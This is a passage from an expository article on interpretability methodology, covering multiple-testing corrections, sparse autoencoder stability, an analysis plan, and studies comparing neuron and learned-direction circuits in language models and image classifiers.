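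Passing the test would support the claim only for the measure the researchers used. Gradient times input can miss redundant features. To claim that directions are at least as relevant to decisions as neurons, researchers would also need to show non-inferiority for logit drops on images that represent the decisions they care about, and to correct for the different numbers of neurons and directions.

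### Testing every layer

If neurons and directions were equally important everywhere, testing each of ResNet50's four groups of layers separately at the 5% level would give about a 19% chance of finding at least one difference. Testing each of the 43 layers would raise the chance to 89%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper similarly finds that, without a correction, some principal components of a language model with random weights correlate significantly with whether a film review is positive.

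Two common corrections both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the Holm procedure compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest j for which the p-value in position j is at most 0.05 × j/m, then accepts the first j results as findings. It limits the expected share of findings that are false.

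Suppose the four groups of layers give these p-values:

| p-value | Holm limit | Significant? | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .004 | .0125 | Yes | .0125 | Yes |
| .020 | .0167 | No | .025 | Yes |
| .030 | .025 | No | .0375 | Yes |
| .200 | .050 | No | .050 | No |

The choice of correction for multiple tests depends on how serious a false finding would be. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tested 24,576 directions in GPT-2-small for a link with the model's mistakes. It used the Holm procedure because the next step was to read and interpret every significant direction by hand. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which compared many pairs of models, used Benjamini-Hochberg.

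To claim that the advantage of directions grows with depth, we need only one test of whether the difference within pairs increases with depth, not a test for every layer. A significant difference in layer4 but not in layer1 wouldn't establish the trend, for the same reason that the ResNet50 and VGG16 results don't show that the networks differ.

This field has not yet settled on standard statistical practices. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists methods for testing thousands of neurons at once among the contributions statisticians could still make.

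### A different dictionary each time

The neurons of a trained network are fixed, but the directions found by dictionary learning may change with the algorithm's random starting values or the sample of images used. A test on only one dictionary does not account for this uncertainty.

Sparse autoencoders can vary a lot between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The autoencoders had about 131,000 directions each and shared only 30% of them.

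To count shared directions, researchers have to match directions across the two dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs them one to one and counts a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is above 0.7. The training runs also need different starting points. *Aligned Training* (2026) argues that one type of autoencoder had seemed unusually stable only because its training runs shared a starting point.

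The directions that don't reappear may matter less for importance than the 30% figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the stable directions carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable direction has little effect by itself. The unstable directions also tend to lie in the same low-dimensional parts of the activation space from one run to the next, so the autoencoders seem to divide the same part of the space differently.

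This can bias comparisons with neurons. Researchers who keep only the directions that reappear will tend to keep the important ones, which favours directions unless they select neurons in a similar way. They could also introduce this bias unintentionally by filtering directions with statistics that predict stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), six statistics from a single training run could distinguish stable directions from unstable ones with a chance of superiority of 0.869, meaning that a randomly chosen stable direction would rank above a randomly chosen unstable one about 87% of the time.

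Colin and colleagues chose NMF partly because it is more stable than sparse autoencoders. But they fitted each dictionary to only 300 images and kept one of its ten directions. If two directions have the largest weight on almost the same number of images, swapping a few images could change which one they keep.

The bootstrap shows how much the result depends on the particular images. We draw 300 images at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, then refit the dictionary, choose a direction by the same rule and measure its importance. We repeat this many times. Méloux and colleagues did something similar for circuits in language models, with 100 resamplings. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

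The repeated fits are not new neurons, however. Twenty dictionaries for each of 80 neurons still give 80 independent pairs at most, not 1,600.

### An analysis plan

A study designed to settle the question for one network could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the claim and the margin.** Before measuring anything, the researchers publish their main measure, the logit drop, and a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. They also explain why a smaller difference wouldn't matter. Gradient times input is a secondary measure.
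2. **Sample enough neurons.** They draw at least 215 neurons at random, spread evenly over as many layers as possible. If scores within a layer turn out to be similar, they will need more.
3. **Separate fitting from testing.** They fit each dictionary to one half of the images and score both members of each pair on the same images from the other half. For each direction, they also score a group of neurons of comparable size.
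4. **Refit the dictionaries.** They fit 20 dictionaries per neuron, with new random starting points and resampled images, and average the 20 differences. This leaves one number per pair.
5. **Test the pairs.** They run a sign-flip test that reverses all the differences in a layer together, so that similar neurons don't count as independent. With 9,999 random reversals, the p-value is (1 + the number of averages at least as far from zero as the real one) / 10,000.
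6. **Report the size of the difference.** They give the average difference with 90% and 95% intervals, from a bootstrap that resamples whole layers. They also report the median and the share of pairs in which the direction scores higher, and they plot every difference.
7. **Apply a fixed rule.** If the 95% interval is entirely above zero, directions are more important. If the 90% interval is entirely above −0.2, they are at least as important, and if it is also entirely below 0.2, the two are equivalent. If none of these holds, and the 95% interval isn't entirely below zero either, the question stays open.
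8. **Test depth once.** A mixed-effects model with random effects for layers, pairs and images tests whether the difference changes with depth. Any tests of single groups of layers use the Holm procedure.
9. **Check a more specific prediction.** Leavitt and Morcos argue that if a network relies on feature-selective directions, removing a direction should do more damage the more selective it is. The researchers can test this by measuring selectivity and accuracy on images that contain the feature.

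To extend the conclusion to image classifiers in general, researchers would repeat the comparison on several network designs, training each design several times. They would average the results for each design and use that one number per design in the final statistical test.

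## What do comparisons in language models show?

Language model researchers usually ask how few elements a model needs. They keep a small set of neurons or learned directions, ablate the rest, and check whether the model still behaves as before. In a 2024 comparison, learned directions did much better than neurons on this test. In 2026, another group found no gap when it used a larger model, read the neurons at a different place and ranked them by a different method.

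### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit, strictly defined, consists of the elements responsible for a behaviour and the connections between them, but the main comparisons of neurons and directions count only the elements.

The standard test behaviour is subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and we can measure how strongly it does so by the logit difference:

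m = logit of "are" − logit of "is"

Each sentence has a partner that switches the subject between singular and plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the model has to choose "have" to agree with "secretaries" rather than "cars".

To find and test a circuit, researchers do the following:

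1. Score every element by its estimated effect on m.
2. Keep the k elements with the highest scores.
3. Replace all the others with their averages (mean ablation) and measure m again.
4. Repeat with different values of k.

Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit reproduces:

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here "nothing" means that every element is ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4.2 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8.

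Completeness reverses the experiment by ablating the circuit and keeping the rest:

completeness = (m(everything except the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

If the logit difference falls to 1.4 without the circuit, the completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low score is good. (This has nothing to do with the completeness property of integrated gradients.)

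We need both faithfulness and completeness because one feature can back up another. In the earlier example, y = min(1, a₁ + a₂), suppose both features are at 1 and ablation sets a feature to zero. A circuit that contains only feature 1 has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because feature 2 alone produces the full output. Only the circuit with both features has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so using both scores can reveal backups that single removals miss.

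### The case for learned directions

Much of the early case for directions was that people could interpret them. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and others used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable directions in a language model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues closely followed that training method and asked whether such directions also give smaller circuits.

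Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each of its layers has an attention step and an MLP, which is a block of neurons that processes each word separately. Both add their outputs to the model's running total. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the running total at every layer. Each SAE had 64 times as many directions as its input vectors had coordinates. They estimated each direction's effect on the choice of verb with integrated gradients, using the partner sentence as the baseline. Then they repeated the procedure with neurons.

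Fewer than 100 SAE directions explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The results for completeness were similar. Ablating a few directions eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while it took ablating hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

Part of this advantage comes from how Marks and colleagues handled reconstruction errors. The SAEs missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and the circuits could include the whole error of one SAE as a single element. The researchers acknowledge that an error is not comparable to one neuron, because it is a full vector that may contain many features. They also found that removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs from the circuits did limited harm, but removing those in the running total severely disrupted the model.

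People also rated the directions as significantly more interpretable than the neurons, and directions in the circuits as more interpretable than randomly chosen ones.

The directions were also useful in practice. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. After the researchers removed the directions that a person had judged irrelevant to the task, accuracy on profession rose to 88.5% and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Removing neurons instead raised accuracy to only 75.5% and lowered the match with gender to only 73.2%.

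### The same test with different neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuits and 40 other pairs to test them. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many directions as the vectors had coordinates.

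Researchers compared neurons in four places: the attention outputs, the MLP outputs, the residual stream (the running total of the layers' outputs) and the activations inside the MLP. When they ranked neurons with integrated gradients, circuits of neurons inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores. Circuits of SAE directions were somewhat smaller still, but ranking with another method, RelP, closed that gap. With RelP, about 200 of the neurons inside the MLPs gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with 32 layers and 14,336 such neurons in each.

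| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Where they read neurons | Attention outputs, MLP outputs and running total | Inside the MLP, before its output projection |
| Ranking method | Integrated gradients | RelP |
| Neurons needed | About 1,500 for half the performance | About 200 for nearly all of it |
| Learned directions needed | Fewer than 100 for most of the performance | About as many as neurons |

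The numbers in the two columns come from different models, so we can't compare them directly. But Arora and colleagues also tested MLP outputs in Llama, so the hundredfold difference between the two places doesn't depend on the change of model.

Neurons inside the MLP kept their advantage over the other kinds of elements when the researchers ranked elements without using the partner sentences, and when they used zero ablation instead of mean ablation. In Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, circuits of these neurons were again far smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and competitive with circuits of SAE directions. Using a larger SAE dictionary for Gemma-2-2B made little difference.

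The test ablates only one kind of activation at a time, so the attention layers keep running whichever neurons are removed. It therefore doesn't show that 200 neurons alone determine the model's choice of verb. The fairest comparison for neurons inside the MLP is with SAEs trained on the MLP's output, because attention stays intact in both cases.

### Why the place of reading matters

An MLP computes its neurons' activations with an elementwise function, multiplies them by a matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the running total. The elementwise function makes the neurons a privileged basis, but the coordinates of the output are not privileged because the projection mixes the neurons.

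Suppose only one neuron in an MLP is active, with an activation of 2, and the projection multiplies it by (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). The output is (1, 1, −1, 1). Describing what the MLP did takes one element before the projection and four after it. In Llama 3.1 8B the output has 4,096 coordinates, so a single neuron can affect thousands of them.

An SAE trained on the output can learn (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) as one of its directions. It then needs one element instead of four output coordinates, but it has only recovered an existing neuron. This may explain some of the advantage of directions in the 2024 comparison. Marks and colleagues say they use "neuron" for any coordinate, whether or not a nonlinear function comes before it.

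Arora and colleagues also found that more neurons inside the MLPs had unusually large estimated effects, so a short list of them captured more of the total effect. These neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers, whereas the important coordinates of the MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

### Why the ranking method matters

The size of a circuit depends on how well we choose its elements. If we rank the neurons badly, we have to keep many unimportant ones before we reach the last important one. A circuit of 1,500 neurons therefore shows that 1,500 are enough, but the model may need fewer.

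RelP is close to gradient times input, but it changes how the slopes are calculated. It runs the model as usual, then treats certain nonlinear steps as multiplication by a constant. In Llama's MLPs, for example, one of these steps is the SiLU function:

SiLU(g) = g × σ(g)

where σ(g) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on g. RelP calculates σ(g) for the current input and holds it fixed. At g = −1.28, the SiLU curve reaches its lowest point, −0.28. The slope there is zero, so gradient times input gives g an importance of 0. RelP uses σ(g) ≈ 0.22 as the slope and gives −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is the whole output.

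Llama's MLPs need a further correction because they multiply two numbers together. If h = s·g·u, with s held constant, g = 2 and u = 3, then h = 6s. Gradient times input gives 2 × 3s = 6s for g and 3 × 2s = 6s for u, which adds up to twice the output. RelP halves both scores so that they add up to h. It also holds fixed the attention pattern and the rescaling of the running total.

Integrated gradients would also handle the SiLU example correctly, but it has to average slopes at many points. Arora and colleagues used ten points, so each estimate took ten backward passes, compared with one for RelP. They argue that integrated gradients is noisy in deep models and hard to calculate accurately.

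RelP isn't better on every test. One benchmark, which tests circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs, measures how far the faithfulness curve is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The average distance was 0.08 both for RelP and for a simpler method that multiplies the change in activation by the ordinary slope. It was 0.10 for a version of integrated gradients and 0.74 for random rankings.

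In the agreement test, RelP improved the circuits of SAE directions slightly for MLP outputs and not at all for the running total. Those circuits may already have been close to the smallest possible, or RelP may suit neurons better than SAE directions. Another ranking method might still find smaller circuits of directions, so the tie applies only to the best circuits that current methods can find.

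### A neuron that helps name capitals

Arora and colleagues tested whether the neurons were also meaningful by putting 50 questions to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An earlier study had found groups of learned directions for such steps in a different model.

For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

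Another test scaled the activation of only the most important "say a capital" neuron, between zero and twice its normal value. In most of the 50 questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". One neuron can therefore have a large and specific effect, like the guacamole neuron in an image classifier, though in both cases the effect may depend on other neurons.

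The main limitation Arora and colleagues acknowledge is that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group neurons and to describe them automatically. There are even more connections than neurons. The top 1,000 neurons for agreement had up to 500,000 possible connections between them, and about 100,000 of these were needed to get a faithfulness above 80%.

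Even a small circuit of neurons can be hard to interpret, because some neurons in the agreement circuits respond to more than one pattern. One of them has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive activations on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

### A benchmark with known variables

One part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests directions and neurons by checking whether a set of features contains a particular variable that the model uses, rather than by counting elements. The benchmark covers four kinds of task: completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

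Suppose the variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. We run the model on one question where the answer is D and another where it is B. Then we take the features that are supposed to contain the position, set them to their values from the second question and leave everything else as it was in the first. If we have found the right features, the model should now answer B.

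Mueller and colleagues found that SAE directions were no better than neurons for this purpose. Their neurons were the coordinates of the model's hidden vectors, which are not necessarily the direct output of an elementwise function. SAEs therefore did not beat even a basis that Arora and colleagues would consider weak.

But the best-performing method, distributed alignment search, does use directions. It learns a change of basis and is trained to find a specified variable. Its success suggests that some variables are spread over many coordinates, and that SAEs, which are trained only to reconstruct activations, often don't isolate them. It also has an advantage over neurons because its directions are fitted to the task, while neurons are fixed.

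*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition based on the benchmark, methods using nonlinear functions during training were substantially better at locating variables. For some variables, the best description may therefore be neither a neuron nor a single direction.

### Does removing one SAE direction change the output?

A set of directions can matter together even if each one has little effect alone, so the directions are worth testing individually. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* for directions that each respond to a single token, which is a word or part of a word. This makes the expected result easy to define, since removing the direction for "seven" should lower the logit of "seven".

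One study removed each single-token direction found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the running total wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text, leaving the reconstruction error in place. For comparison, it also removed randomly chosen directions from the same SAE that had similar activations but responded to more than one token. It tested all 208 layers with available SAEs across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of those layers, removing the single-token directions lowered the logit of their own token significantly more than removing the comparison directions did, after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

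The researchers chose directions that point towards a token's embedding, which could by itself explain their effect on that token. To check this, they compared these directions with others equally well aligned with an embedding, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

Most of the effects were small, however. In Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.006 or 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers, depending on the SAE, and 0.182 or 0.262 in the last quarter. About half of the directions were for ordinary nouns, and only 13% of these changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of the directions for numbers and digits.

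The results also depended on the SAE used. In two Gemma models, Cho and colleagues compared 627 pairs of directions for the same token from two families of SAE. Directions from one family had clearly larger effects on later layers. With a third family, LlamaScope, the token's rank in the same layer stayed within twice its original value after 96–98% of removals, compared with 62–71% for the corresponding SAEs on the Gemma-2 models. The high LlamaScope figure suggests that other directions carried the same information. But the two sets of SAEs were applied to different language models, so the gap may come from the models themselves.

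The study provides evidence that many single SAE directions affect the output. It doesn't show whether they matter more than neurons, because it compared them only with other SAE directions.

### Directions that match a feature but never respond to it

SAE directions can also look right but have no effect when they are removed. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied this in a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 directions on the network's activations, paired each feature with the most similar direction, and counted the feature as recovered if their cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, was at least 0.90.

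In a good SAE, all 22 features were recovered, but two of the matching directions were never active when their feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, this was true of three out of 18. (The abstract gives a figure of up to 77%, from an earlier run. That is 17 of all 22 pairs in the poor SAE, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as similar enough to count as recovered.)

The cause in the good SAE was a form of superposition described by Elhage and colleagues, in which two features point in opposite directions. Suppose feature A is (1, 0) and feature B is (−1, 0). The SAE can learn (1, 0) as a single direction for both. This direction matches B perfectly if we ignore the sign, but an SAE's weights can't be negative, so its weight is already 0 whenever B is present and setting it to zero changes nothing.

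Bal could still use the direction to control feature B. When Bal subtracted some of it from the activation, the output for B rose 200 to 300 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. A logit drop of zero can therefore mean that the dictionary has no active element for the feature, even though the network uses that direction.

Bal also tested 83 concepts in one layer of GPT-2-small with a public SAE. Only seven had a matching direction, even after Bal lowered the required similarity to 0.5, and one of those seven directions was never active when it should have been. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

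*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) had earlier reported a similar problem in small models trained on formal languages. It found SAE features that were clearly meaningful, but changing them didn't have the intended effects. Features with predictable effects emerged only after the researchers changed how they trained the SAE.

### Do the same elements matter every time?

If a circuit describes how a model does addition, roughly the same elements should matter for every sum, and they should matter less for other tasks. Li and Subramani measured both properties on the six tasks and five models described earlier. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the 10% of elements with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the elements that appeared in at least half of these lists.

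They measured consistency by the average share of each example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity by comparing two drops in accuracy:

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing other tasks' circuits

Circuits of whole attention heads and MLPs were consistent but not specific. With integrated gradients, their median consistency was 88.6%, but removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit (the specificity gap). Circuits of neurons were much less consistent but more specific, with a median consistency of 3.9% and a specificity gap of 29.4 points. RelP gave similar results for neurons, at 4.5% and 26.8 points.

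For Gemma-2-2B, they also built circuits from SAE directions:

| Elements in the circuit | Average consistency | Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons inside the MLPs | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE directions | 17.3% | 28.3% |

SAE directions were more consistent than neurons, but most of the difference came from addition, where SAE directions scored 41% and neurons 4%. The two were about equally specific. An SAE with four times as many directions was no more consistent on the three tasks tested.

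The circuits of SAE directions were also about ten times smaller, with 226 elements on average against 2,242 neurons. This is weaker evidence for directions than it looks, because the researchers started with lists of directions that were 8 to 22 times shorter than the lists of neurons. For each example, they took the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000 neurons. For SAEs, they took the top 10% of only those directions whose activation differed between the two versions of a prompt, which left about 1,100 to 3,100 directions.

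The comparison may also understate the importance of the directions. The SAEs left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and the researchers kept this error unchanged when they removed directions. Some of the information they were trying to remove may have survived in that error.

Elements can be important even when the consistency score is low. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, removing the 256 directions in the shared circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top directions made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared directions represent the sentence template, while the directions that select the name vary between examples.

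The ranking method also affected which neurons were included in a circuit. For the same task, the circuits found with integrated gradients and with RelP shared only 16% of their combined neurons. The 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuit for agreement may therefore not be the only ones that could perform that task.

### What supporters of learned directions can reply

One reasonable reply is that the dictionaries will improve. Marks and colleagues noticed that circuits built from better SAEs relied less on reconstruction errors, and they designed their method so that others could substitute new dictionaries. But larger dictionaries alone made little difference to circuit size in the Gemma models or to consistency in Li and Subramani's study.

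Others would say that an SAE is the wrong kind of dictionary. An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, while a transcoder learns to compute a whole MLP's output from its input through a small number of active directions. A cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of several later layers. The study of state capitals that Arora and colleagues imitated used cross-layer transcoders.

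Arora and colleagues found similar groups of neurons for the Dallas question, but they selected them by hand, knowing which groups the earlier study had found. They didn't compare the sizes of neuron and transcoder circuits on the same model. They point out that the developers of the cross-layer method hadn't done so either. The developers had compared their directions with neurons chosen by the strength of their activations, not by their estimated effect on the output. So transcoders might still beat neurons in a fair test.

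The strongest reply may be that readability matters more than size, because a circuit of 100 readable directions is more useful than one of 100 neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues' ratings support this, as does their experiment with professions, where removing directions worked much better than removing neurons. But they didn't read their neurons inside the MLP, so we would need to repeat both tests with Arora and colleagues' neurons to know how much of the advantage would remain.

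### What applies to image classifiers

The clearest lesson for image classifiers is to check which part of the network the neurons come from. ResNet50 applies a ReLU each time a block adds its output to the running total, so its activations after a ReLU are already in a privileged basis. The hundredfold improvement in Llama came from moving to such a basis, so we shouldn't expect a similar gain in ResNet50. Changing the basis could matter more in vision transformers, which have the same kind of running total and MLPs as language models.

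In ResNet50 and VGG16, RelP would give the same scores as gradient times input, the measure that Colin and colleagues used in 2026. For a ReLU, RelP holds the output divided by the input constant. This ratio is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, the same as the ReLU's slope. The other steps in these networks are linear or select the largest of several values, so RelP doesn't change their gradients either.

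The problem with opposite features is also less likely to affect their study, because two features can't point in exactly opposite directions when no activation is negative.

The method's paired inputs are harder to transfer to images. Replacing "The parents" with "The parent" changes the correct answer and almost nothing else. A photograph of a St Bernard has no such natural partner, because editing it to show another breed would also change the fur, the shape of the head and perhaps the shadows. The choice of partner matters because it determines which information the circuit has to contain.

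The studies also differ in that Colin and colleagues compared the average importance of one neuron with that of one direction, whereas a circuit test counts how many elements the network needs together. If a network has a few very important neurons and thousands of unimportant ones, its neurons will have a low average importance but may still form a small circuit. A tie between neurons and directions in Llama therefore doesn't predict a tie in ResNet50. Researchers could check by running the circuit test on an image classifier, keeping the top k neurons or directions for a class, replacing the rest with their averages and plotting faithfulness against k.
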